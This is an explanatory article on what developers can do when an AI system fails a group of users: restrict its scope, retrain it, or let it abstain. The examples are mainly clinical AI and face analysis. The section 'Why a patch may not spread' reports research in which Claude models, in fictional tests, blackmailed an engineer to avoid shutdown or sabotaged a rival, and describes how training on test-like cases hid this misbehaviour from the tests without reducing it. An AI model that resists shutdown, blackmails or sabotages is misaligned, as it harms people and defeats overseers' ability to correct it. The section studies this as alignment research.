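# Restricting or retraining an AI system that fails for some of its users

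## The choice when an AI system works for most users and fails for some

An AI system that is accurate on average can still fail an identifiable *group* of the people who depend on it. A skin-cancer classifier may do well on pale skin and poorly on dark skin, and a model that reads chest X-rays may lose accuracy when it is used at another hospital. A group can be any set of people that someone can describe and measure separately, such as an age band, the speakers of a language or the patients of one clinic. Most of the measurements of such failures come from medicine.

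A developer who finds a gap like this has four options. The first is to release the system to everyone and accept the extra errors in the badly served group. The second is to delay it for everyone until it works for all. The third is *scoped deployment*, which means using the system only inside its *validated domain*, the people, tasks and conditions for which someone has tested it and found that it meets a stated standard. The ethicists Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, call these three options expedited, delayed and selective deployment. The fourth is *retraining*, which changes the model itself through new data, a new training objective or a replacement model. Retraining takes time, so the developer still has to choose one of the first three options for the old system in the meantime.

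### Ten thousand cases

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 cases, 9,000 come from group A and 1,000 from group B. The AI decides 95% of A's cases correctly and 70% of B's. Human professionals decide 88% correctly in both groups. Multiplying each error rate by the number of cases in the group gives the following error totals.

| Who decides | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1,080 | 120 | 1,200 |
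| AI for all | 450 | 300 | 750 |
| AI for A, humans for B | 450 | 120 | 570 |

Across all cases, the AI is 92.5% accurate and the humans are 88% accurate, so a hospital that compares only averages will use the AI for everyone. Total errors then fall by 450, but errors in group B rise from 120 to 300.

Splitting the cases gives the lowest total in the table and leaves B no worse off than before, with the same 120 errors. B is still behind A, though, with an error rate of 12% compared with A's 5%. When humans decided everything, both groups had a rate of 12%. Delay would keep that equality but lead to 630 extra errors, all of them in A, for as long as the delay lasts. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, which means making outcomes more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

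A retrained model that reached 95% on both groups would bring the total to 500 errors. If accuracy on A stays at 95%, the new model must exceed 88% on B to beat the split. Because A is nine times the size of B, losing one point of accuracy on A adds 90 errors, as many as gaining nine points on B would remove. If accuracy on A fell to 94%, the model would need 97% on B just to match the split.

These calculations assume that someone can tell a B case from an A case before the decision, that the humans stay at 88% when they see only B's cases, and that all errors are equally serious, which isn't true of a missed tumour and a needless biopsy.

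Real systems show a milder version of the pattern. *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2026) pooled 171 studies of AI systems in clinical use. In the country or city where a system was developed, the AI was right 82.9% of the time and clinicians 77.3%. Elsewhere, the AI was right 74.1% of the time and clinicians 76.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain. So the AI's advantage disappears outside the place where it was developed, but the review does not establish that it does worse there than clinicians. The review also covers systems from more than two decades, most of them built for a single task.

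### Where the limit can run

A developer can limit which people a system serves. *Exclusion* is this kind of scoped deployment, in which a named group is left out. A limit can also apply to the task or setting, as when a hospital uses a model to sort X-rays by urgency but never to diagnose. Alternatively, the system can remain available to everyone and sort cases individually, usually by the model's confidence. The model answers if its confidence is above a threshold; otherwise, it abstains or a human takes over.

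An Apple Watch feature that looks for signs of high blood pressure in the watch's optical pulse readings combines all three kinds of limit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in September 2025. The clearance limits the feature by group, to adults aged 22 and over who have no earlier diagnosis and are not pregnant (FDA, 2025). It also limits the feature by task, ruling out its use to monitor treatment. The software adds a limit by case, sending no alert when the watch has collected too little data, though this depends on the quantity of data and not on confidence.

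An AI system that performs measurably worse for some users is not always restricted. In Apple's trial, the feature's sensitivity (the share of people with high blood pressure whom it alerts) was about 31% lower in users under 60 than in older users, after adjustment for other differences. Apple described the gap as clinically acceptable because older people are at higher risk, and the clearance covers both age groups.

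The legal term for the limit on a label is *intended purpose* in the EU's AI Act and *indications for use* in American device law. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as stated in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the FDA's *PMA Labeling* guidance, which covers devices that need full premarket approval, indications for use include a description of the patient population, and differences related to sex or race belong in the labelling.

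The EU's definition therefore lets the provider decide what counts as intended use, but the Act also covers some uses outside it. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for a high-risk system must describe the known risks of such misuse, the accuracy found in testing and, "when appropriate", the performance for specific groups. The phrase "when appropriate" gives the provider some discretion. These requirements are not yet in force. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and from August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

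Restricting a system by group works only if the people it fails form a group that someone can identify in advance. Goetz, Seedat and colleagues (2024) warn in *Generalization* that such groups may not match categories of age, sex or ethnicity. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) supports this with groups derived from the data, across which accuracy ranged from 61% to 91%. Some were groups that few labels would mention, such as patients with support devices who needed an interpreter. The group on which the model did worst was defined mainly by the model's own positive predictions, so nobody could have identified its members before running the model. High accuracy could also hide failures. Among men with a high body mass index, accuracy was 89%, but the model detected only about one in ten of those who had the condition. Most of these men did not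 have it, so a model could be accurate for them while rarely predicting it.

A single setting can also include both patients for whom a model works and patients for whom it fails. *External validation* tests a model at a hospital that did not supply its training data. A single accuracy figure from such a test averages over patients who resemble those in the development data and patients who don't. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separated the two groups and found that performance differed substantially between them. In three of the hospitals, a large share of patients were unlike those in the development data, and error rates among them were considerably higher. Either allowing or barring the model for everyone at such a hospital would be wrong for many patients, which is the best argument for deciding case by case.

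### What "validated" can mean for a small group

Suppose that group B supplies 50 test cases and the AI gets every one right. Let *p* be its true error rate on B. If the cases are independent, the chance of 50 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has shrunk to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^50 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

A flawless test is therefore compatible with almost 6 errors in every 100 cases, which is more than the AI makes in group A. With 500 flawless cases the same formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/500), or about 0.6%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases comes to nearly the same thing.)

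The results are harder to interpret when the AI makes some errors. If it gets 6 of the 50 cases wrong, its measured error rate is 12%, the same as the humans' rate, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 5% to 24%. The AI could be as accurate for B as it is for A, or it could have twice the humans' error rate, so the hospital can't tell from these cases whether the AI or the humans should decide.

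The number of cases needed depends on the standard. If the standard is only that the AI errs less often than the humans' 12%, 24 cases without an error are enough. But a model with a true error rate of 5% has only about a 30% chance of getting all 24 right, so a test that small would usually reject it even though it errs less often than the humans.

Apple's trial was large by these measures, but it still included only about 200 Asian users, 10.9% of the 1,863 people in the main analysis (Apple, 2025). If high blood pressure was as common among them as in the whole sample, about 60 had it, and the estimate of sensitivity for Asian users rests on those 60. The feature's sensitivity in non-Asian users was 1.42 times that in Asian users, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 2.35. Because the interval includes 1, Apple classed the difference as nonsignificant and described performance as "on par".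 But the interval is also consistent with the feature catching high blood pressure more than twice as often in non-Asian users. A gap of almost the same size between Hispanic and non-Hispanic users (a ratio of 1.41) was significant because its interval was narrower. Finding no significant difference is much weaker evidence than finding that the groups fare equally, so a system whose label relies on the first has not been validated for the small group.

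Bigger databases help less than one might hope, because analysts can always divide them into smaller groups. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, Adu Bonsu (2026) used about 50,000 intensive-care admissions to find which of 158 groups had the most disagreement between two models that predict death in hospital. Only one group, patients with a cardiac diagnosis, gave a result that was both statistically clear and backed by enough cases. Cardiac patients aged 80 and over had the highest score, but there were too few of them to support a conclusion. Statisticians can make such estimates more precise by using information from other groups, as *Model-based metrics* (2021) proposes. This requires assuming that the small group resembles the rest, which is often what is in doubt.

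### Why the group fails

A gap in accuracy between two groups shows only that scores and outcomes relate differently in them, not why. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) describes several differences in the data that can cause this. Four causes are common, and each calls for a different response.

Too little data is the cause people think of first. Breast cancer is about a hundred times rarer in men than in women, and Goetz and colleagues describe a prognostic model that was trained only on women and that they expect to underperform for men. Collecting new data should help, and developers can meanwhile limit the release to the groups the model works for. However, a group with few training cases also has few test cases, which makes the model's performance for that group harder to measure. Rebalancing the data does not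 always work either. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* describes a heart-failure model that did worse for younger Black patients, and neither a rebalanced dataset nor separate models for each race fully closed the gap.

A model can also learn a misleading cue. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of a dataset in which race is correlated with disease because some patients have poorer access to care. Classifiers distinguished White from non-White patients by chest X-ray with an AUC of about 0.94, meaning that they ranked a random pair of patients, one from each group, in the right order about 94% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A disease model trained on such data can therefore use race as a shortcut, and it will make errors where access to care follows a different pattern. More data from the same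 source would only reinforce the shortcut. The developer needs to add cases in which race does not predict disease, or to restrict the model to settings like the one its training data came from.

A badly set threshold is the easiest fault to repair. Most classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns that score into a yes or a no. If group B's scores all run a little higher than group A's, the model may rank B's sick patients above its healthy ones and still flag too many of the healthy ones. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a significant race difference in ranking. At the shared threshold, 107 of the models had a significant race difference in false alarms at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the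 other hospital, 54 did, with a median of 6. The pattern held in 299 further models, including some built on race-balanced data, so retraining on such data would not have closed the gap. If group B's 70% in the worked example came from such a shift in scores, the developer might recover much of the loss by adjusting group B's threshold. The paper did not test that remedy, which requires the hospital to know and use each patient's race.

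A failure is hardest to repair when the model predicts something that means different things in different groups. A widely used American algorithm used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that correcting this would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. More cost data would not have fixed the error, because the model was already predicting cost correctly.

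Diagnoses can have the same defect when doctors label one group by different criteria or miss its disease more often. Jones and Glocker simulated this by relabelling a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. When group membership was hard to tell from the images, accuracy did not fall significantly, because the model learned the right rule from the correctly labelled patients. When it was easy to tell, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) suggests that some disparities in how disease appears in the data may be impossible to fix without better data.

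Incorrect labels distort a model's evaluation as well as its training. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (2022) points out that a fair model, one that recognises disease the doctors missed, would appear to do worse on the underdiagnosed group, because its correct answers count as errors. A developer who has only these labels cannot tell where the model's validated domain ends. Handing the group's cases to the doctors who wrote the labels may not help either.

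## Retraining a system so that it works for the failing group

Before paying for a new model, a developer can estimate how much retraining could reduce a group's error. Statisticians split a model's error into noise, bias and variance. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) applied that split to each group separately.

Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make from the same inputs. If two patients have identical records and only one of them dies, no model that sees just those records can be right about both. To define the other two parts, imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh sample of the same size, and letting the resulting models vote on every case. Bias is the error that arises because the majority vote differs from the best possible prediction. Variance is the error that arises because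 a single model differs from the vote. For each group *g*,

error(*g*) = noise(*g*) + bias(*g*) + variance(*g*)

so the gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance. (With yes-or-no predictions, variance can count negatively, because a model that departs from a wrong vote is right.)

More data from the group reduces variance. A different kind of model reduces bias, which is high when the current kind is too rigid to fit the group. For example, a simple formula may suit patients under 60 but not older ones. Only new inputs reduce noise, such as a blood test the hospital had not been recording.

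If the data for group B are noisier than the data for group A, even the best possible model will make more errors on B. Chen and colleagues prove that, without new inputs, developers can then equalise the error rates only by moving the model away from that optimum. This means levelling down, or closing the gap by making the model worse for A. Developers can also level down long before the model reaches the optimum. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022) reports that many fairness methods for image classifiers reduced accuracy in every group, including the worst served.

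### Reading a learning curve

Noise is hard to measure directly, but a developer can train the model on larger and larger samples and plot the group's error against the number of training cases. The points usually fall near a curve of the form

error(*n*) = *αn*^(−*β*) + *δ*

where *n* is the number of training cases from the group, *α* and *β* describe the part of the error that shrinks with more data, and *δ* is the part that no amount of the same data will remove.

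Suppose the AI in the 10,000-case example learned from 1,000 group B cases, its error rate on B is 30%, and *β* is 0.5, so that quadrupling the data halves the removable part of the error. If *δ* is 5%, the error falls to 17.5% with 4,000 cases and to 10% with 25,000. If *δ* is 15%, the error is still 22.5% with 4,000 cases and never falls below 15%. Human professionals have a 12% error rate on B, so in the second case they will always do better than this model, and the developer should look for new inputs or leave B's cases to them. Both curves pass through 30% at 1,000 cases, so the developer can't tell from that measurement alone which one applies. Even several measurements may not be enough, because in small samples the removable part of the error is so large that it obscures *δ*.

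Chen and colleagues tested the effect of more training data using census records from 32,561 people and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed high-earning women more often than high-earning men. That gap shrank by 40% when the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, but they estimated from fitted curves that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain with unlimited data. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41% of high-earning women and 16% of high-earning men, a much wider gap than in other occupations. One possible reason is that the recorded variables explain managers' pay better for men than for women. In that case, recording more detail about managerial jobs would help more than adding people to the training set.

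A group's size is a poor guide to the remedy it needs. When the same researchers predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate, although they made up only 3.4% of the sample and White patients made up 71%. More data narrowed some, but not all, of the gaps between ethnic groups.

The method also takes the labels as correct, so underdiagnosis in one group would distort a learning curve too.

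### Reweighting and group-robust training

If variance is the problem, the obvious remedy is to collect more cases from the group. A developer who can't do that can give the existing cases more weight. Ordinary training minimises the average *loss*, a penalty that grows as predictions get worse. If B supplies a tenth of the training data, a rule that helps A a little and hurts B a lot can still lower the average. Reweighting multiplies the penalty on each B case by nine, which gives the two groups equal influence. Subsampling achieves the same balance by discarding eight of every nine A cases. Neither method adds information about B, and a model trained with heavy weights may just fit the quirks of the few B cases it has.

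Group-robust training adjusts the weights as it goes. The standard version for neural networks is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted to large networks. Write *L*(*θ*, *g*) for the average loss of a model with parameters *θ* on the training cases from group *g*. Group DRO looks for

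min over *θ* of [ max over *g* of *L*(*θ*, *g*) ]

that is, for the model whose worst group does as well as possible. At each step the algorithm measures the loss on some training cases, raises the weight of the groups with high losses, and updates the model using the new weights. Once B is no longer the worst group, the weight moves elsewhere.

The algorithm needs a group label for every training case to compute *L*(*θ*, *g*), but the finished model doesn't need the label. Exclusion instead requires someone to know each person's group at the moment of use.

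Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three datasets, each containing a misleading cue. In Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water so that most waterbirds appeared against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the model had to recognise blond hair, and few of the blond people were men. In MultiNLI, it had to judge whether one sentence contradicted another, and words such as "never" were common in the contradictions.

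At first, group DRO helped little on two of the three datasets. A large network can memorise its training data, and once it gets every training case right, the loss is close to zero in every group. The algorithm then has almost no loss left to reduce, even though the model still fails on new cases from the worst group. The remedy was to stop the network from memorising, either by ending training early or by penalising large parameters. The table compares ordinary training with group DRO stopped early.

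| Test accuracy | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0% | 86.0% | 97.3% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 88.3% | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | 65.7% | 77.7% | 82.5% | 81.4% |

The worst groups gained 12 to 47 points, while the average fell by only 1 to 4. However, the researchers knew which cue was misleading and defined the groups by it.

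If noisy labels keep B's loss high, B remains the worst group however long training lasts, and the algorithm keeps favouring it at A's expense. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the model will then either overfit the noise or end up with unequal losses anyway.

Some methods try to do without group labels. They train an ordinary model first, treat the cases it gets wrong as probably belonging to the minority group, and give those cases more weight in a second round of training. But developers still tend to use group labels at the end, to choose among several versions of the model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compared many such methods and used worst-group accuracy to pick the final version for each. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) makes the related criticism that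 many evaluations assume full knowledge of the relevant groups. A method that depends on such knowledge would fail for the hidden groups described earlier.

### Retraining the last layer

An image classifier's early layers turn a picture into a list of features, and its last layer weighs those features to classify the picture. A classifier that fails a group may lack the right features, or have them but weigh them badly. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that the weighting is often the problem.

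A network trained on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time classified 73.8% of its worst group correctly. When the backgrounds were replaced with plain grey, it scored 93.7%, against 94.7% for a network trained on balanced data. A network trained only on matching images rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks trained on unbalanced data had learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

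To repair the model, the developer keeps the early layers and fits a new last layer on a small set of images in which every group is equally common. This is ordinary logistic regression, and it takes minutes on a single graphics processor even for a large image model. The network should not have trained on these images before, because reusing training images works noticeably less well.

A new last layer can't use a feature that the network never learned. In one artificial test, half of each image showed a simple digit that always matched the label, and the other half showed a car or a truck. Because the digit was much easier to learn, the new last layer could not reliably tell the vehicles apart. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that retraining the last layer on medical images could improve accuracy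 for the worst-performing group but left the model open to misleading cues.

The method does little harm to other groups. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found that average accuracy across four benchmarks was close to that of ordinary training. Group DRO is slower but can change the whole network. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which used small training sets of about 800 to 1,200 images, Group DRO generally produced the stronger correction. As accuracy improved for the minority, it fell for the majority on one dataset but stayed high on another.

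Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers and small language models. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tested something closer to a current assistant by fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight language model from late 2024. Standard group DRO gave lower losses than plain fine-tuning. A new variant, which limits how much extra weight a high-loss group can receive, lowered the loss in all nine categories measured and averaged 34% below standard group DRO. So group-robust training can beat plain training on a large language model without moving the error from one category to another. These figures are for loss, though, and a lower loss does not always mean proportionally fewer wrong answers.

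### A separate model for each group

A developer can also train one model on A alone and another on B alone. This suits a gap caused by bias, where the inputs relate to the outcome differently in the two groups, but it requires plenty of data from both. When data are scarce, it can increase errors. Chen and colleagues found in preliminary tests that separate classifiers raised the error rates of both groups, because each classifier had fewer cases and couldn't learn from the other group's. Separate models also fell short in the heart-failure example described earlier.

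### The face-analysis audits

The best-known successful repair began with an audit of commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. No product was wrong about more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test after all three companies had released new versions, and added products from Amazon and Kairos. These were the error rates for darker-skinned women:

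| Company | First audit | Second audit |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The new versions came out within seven months of the first audit, so a large failure can shrink quickly when a company has the money and a reason to act. The error rates of Amazon and Kairos, which serve as a rough comparison group, suggest that general progress in the industry alone would not have fixed the problem. But the second audit used the same photographs as the first, so it could not show how far the improvement extended to other kinds of pictures.

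In 2019, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the third part of their *Face Recognition Vendor Test*, which examined 189 face-matching algorithms. When the algorithms judged whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and Black faces than for white ones. Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low false-match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the choice of training data matters. Such differences have lasted well beyond 2019, and the British Home Office decided to replace a police face-search algorithm because of them.

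In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification from its face-analysis service, even though the classifier's measured error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5%. Greater accuracy did not resolve the objection that software should not infer gender from a face at all.

### What retraining costs

The gender classifiers improved for darker-skinned women without an obvious loss to anyone else, but Group DRO's results show that a developer can't count on avoiding such a loss. In the 10,000-case example, retraining might raise accuracy on B from 70% to 90% but lower accuracy on A from 95% to 94%.

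| Who decides | Errors in A | Errors in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old AI for A, humans for B | 450 | 120 | 570 |
| Retrained AI for everyone | 540 | 100 | 640 |
| Old AI for A, retrained AI for B | 450 | 100 | 550 |

Compared with exclusion, giving everyone the retrained model produces 20 fewer errors in group B but 90 more in group A, a net increase of 70. A hospital that prefers retraining on these figures alone must count an error in B as at least 4.5 times as bad as an error in A. It might also care about the gap in error rates between the groups, which is 4 percentage points with the retrained model and 7 under exclusion.

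A hospital can avoid this conflict by keeping the old model for group A and using the new one for group B, as in the last row of the table. If it can exclude B, it can already tell the two groups' cases apart. Using both models gives the fewest errors and leaves neither group worse off than under exclusion. Running two models costs more, and the law may restrict sorting people by a trait such as race, but those legal limits would also apply to exclusion. The case for giving everyone the retrained model is therefore strongest where sorting people by group is impossible or not allowed, which also rules out excluding a group.

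Retraining also takes time. While the developer works on the new model, the old AI makes 180 more errors than humans would in every 1,000 B cases it handles. The retrained model will later make only 20 fewer errors per 1,000 cases than humans would. Each month on the old AI therefore adds as many errors as nine months on the new one will remove, so B will see a net reduction in errors much sooner if humans take its cases in the meantime.

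Collecting the necessary data may take years. On the more optimistic of the two learning curves above, reaching a 10% error rate took 25,000 training cases from B, 24,000 more than the developer had. Since one case in ten comes from B, the hospital would have to see 240,000 patients to collect those 24,000 cases. For a rare disease, or a language with few speakers online, that many cases may not exist anywhere.

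Checking the result also takes data. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a way to calculate the smallest disparity that an audit can detect in a group of a given size, and warns that standard fairness measures often produce false alarms in small groups. By a similar calculation, the hospital would need about 2,000 test cases from B to have an 80% chance of distinguishing the retrained model's 10% error rate from the humans' 12% at the usual 5% significance level. The developer can't train on those cases, even if cases from B are scarce. With only a few hundred, the hospital could confirm that the new model is far better than the old one but not that it is better than the humans, which it needs to know before ending an exclusion.

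### Why a patch may not spread

Retraining may improve a model only on the kinds of cases that the developer supplies. A new last layer fitted on images with varied backgrounds will rely less on the background, but the fitting does not penalize reliance on another cue, such as the mark that one hospital leaves on its X-rays, if that cue still predicts the label in the new images.

Recent work on language models examines this problem in detail, although the models fail in certain situations rather than for certain people. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a rival's work. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, and its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell from 22% to 15%. Training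 on transcripts in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of that material reduced it to about 1%.

Training on scenarios like the tests made the problem look almost solved on those tests, but it did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without doing much to reduce it overall. The equivalent for a badly served group would be retraining a model on cases resembling the audit that exposed the failure, then running the same audit again.

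Training material that looked less like the tests worked better. In one dataset, the user rather than the AI faced an ethical dilemma, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Training on this dataset matched the best test result with about 1/28 as much text, and produced the model that did best on the audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories involved anything like blackmail. The researchers think that teaching the reasons for good behaviour carries over better than demonstrating the behaviour alone, but they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

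The same retraining can also generalise differently in different models. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both identical fine-tuning, and the models generalised to different values. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI result in which rewarding traits such as truthfulness led to broad improvements. They succeeded with one open model, including in subject areas absent from the training, but got much weaker results with others.

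Fixes are becoming easier to produce. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude retrained models on its own to reduce ten kinds of failure, such as deception and privacy violations. It improved results on the target benchmarks for all ten without degrading the models' capabilities. This is strong evidence that retraining can fix what a developer measures, but weaker evidence that the fix extends to situations outside the benchmarks. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

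The lesson about testing applies to medical AI, but none of these rates do, because reading a scan is a very different task from resisting a temptation to blackmail. A developer who retrains a skin-cancer classifier on photographs of dark skin from two clinics should test it on patients from a third clinic, with different cameras and doctors, before extending its validated domain to dark-skinned patients in general.

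## How a model abstains, and whose cases it declines

Retraining needs data that a small group may be unable to supply, and exclusion needs someone who can tell who belongs to the group. Abstention may avoid both requirements if the model's confidence is low wherever it fails, because the model will then decline the hard cases from group B without anyone having to define the group first. But a model is often confident when it is wrong about the worst-served group, and abstention can then lower accuracy for that group while overall accuracy improves.

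### Confidence, coverage and selective accuracy

For each case *x*, a selective classifier produces a prediction *ŷ*(*x*) and a confidence score *s*(*x*). It answers if the score reaches a threshold *τ* and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those cases alone:

coverage(*τ*) = P[ *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ* ]

selective accuracy(*τ*) = P[ *ŷ*(*x*) = *y* | *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ* ]

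where *y* is the correct answer. Plotting selective accuracy against coverage for every possible threshold gives the accuracy-coverage curve, which usually climbs as coverage falls.

The most common confidence score for a neural network is the softmax response, the probability that the network assigns to its top answer. An alternative, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the results vary. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) compared the two on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the network answered 60% of the photographs, it was wrong on 10% of those with softmax response and on more than 20% with dropout. To decide which cases to decline, the score only has to rank right answers above wrong ones, so it doesn't have to be a true probability.

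In the 10,000-case example, the AI makes 750 errors. A perfect ranking would put all 750 at the bottom, so the AI could decline them and be right on the other 9,250. Real rankings fall well short of that. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) divides the shortfall into five measurable parts, including noise in the data, a model too limited for the task, and errors in the ranking itself.

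There are also two reasons to decline a case, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity and novelty. An ambiguous case lies near the border between two answers, and a novel case is unlike the training data. Softmax response is better suited to ambiguity, because a network can assign a high probability to its answer even when the input resembles nothing it has trained on. It can therefore fail to decline cases from a group that was nearly absent from the training data.

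### Chow's rule

The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out where the threshold should lie in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and an abstention costs *d*. If the model's best answer has probability *p* of being right, then answering costs 1 − *p* on average. Abstaining is cheaper when

1 − *p* > *d*, that is, when *p* < 1 − *d*

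*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a penalty of 0.2 for abstaining, compared with 1 for an error. With these penalties, the model should answer only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. In a yes-or-no problem, the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so a model should never abstain if the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error.

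The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. Let *q* be the probability that a patient has a tumour, and suppose the penalty is 10 for missing a tumour, 1 for a needless biopsy and 0.5 for abstaining. The average penalty is then 10*q* for answering "no tumour" and 1 − *q* for answering "tumour". Both exceed 0.5 when *q* is between 5% and 50%, so the model should abstain in that range. It should therefore abstain for a patient with a 10% chance of a tumour, even though "no tumour" would be right 90% of the time.

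Few hospitals could put a price on an abstention. They can more easily set a maximum error rate and ask for the highest coverage that meets it, or set a minimum coverage and ask for the lowest error rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that all three formulations lead to the same strategy: rank cases by expected cost, answer those below a cutoff and decline those above it. (Cases exactly at the cutoff may need a coin toss.)

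All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's single threshold is no longer optimal when the model estimates them badly, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The same problem arises when the estimates are wrong for one group of people. If a model reports 90% confidence on a set of B's cases but gets only 70% of them right, the expected loss per case is 0.3 for answering and 0.2 for abstaining. The model should decline these cases, but with a threshold of 80% it answers all of them.

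Correct probabilities don't make the groups equal either. Suppose the model's confidence is accurate in both groups and it answers only when its confidence is above 80%. If most of A's answered cases score near 97% and most of B's score near 85%, A's answers will be right about 97% of the time and B's about 85%. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) makes the equivalent point that a single threshold for yes-or-no decisions generally makes them more reliable for one group than for another, even if the score is perfectly calibrated within each. This inequality is less troubling than overconfidence, because every answer B receives is still worth more than an abstention.

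### Guaranteeing an error rate

A developer can choose a threshold on held-out data, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training, and attach a statistical guarantee to it. Suppose that at some threshold the model answers *n* of the held-out cases and gets *k* wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv look for the error rate *b* so high that a model with that rate would make *k* or fewer errors only with a small probability *δ*:

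Σ (from *j* = 0 to *k*) C(*n*, *j*) *b*^*j* (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = *δ*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. The true error rate is below *b* with probability at least 1 − *δ*. When *k* is zero, the equation reduces to (1 − *b*)^*n* = *δ*, the formula that gave an upper bound of almost 6% for 50 flawless cases.

The developer then searches for a threshold whose bound is just below the target. Each threshold tried is another chance to pass by luck, so the method divides *δ* among the attempts. A search that halves the range each time needs only 13 attempts for 5,000 cases, which keeps this correction small.

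Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that was 93.5% accurate when it answered everything. They asked for an error rate of at most 2%, with 99.9% confidence. The network answered 84.7% of the test photographs and was wrong on 1.5% of those it answered.

Conformal methods, which also use held-out cases to attach guarantees to a model's output, come in a weaker form that controls only the expected error rate. One such rule picks the lowest threshold at which

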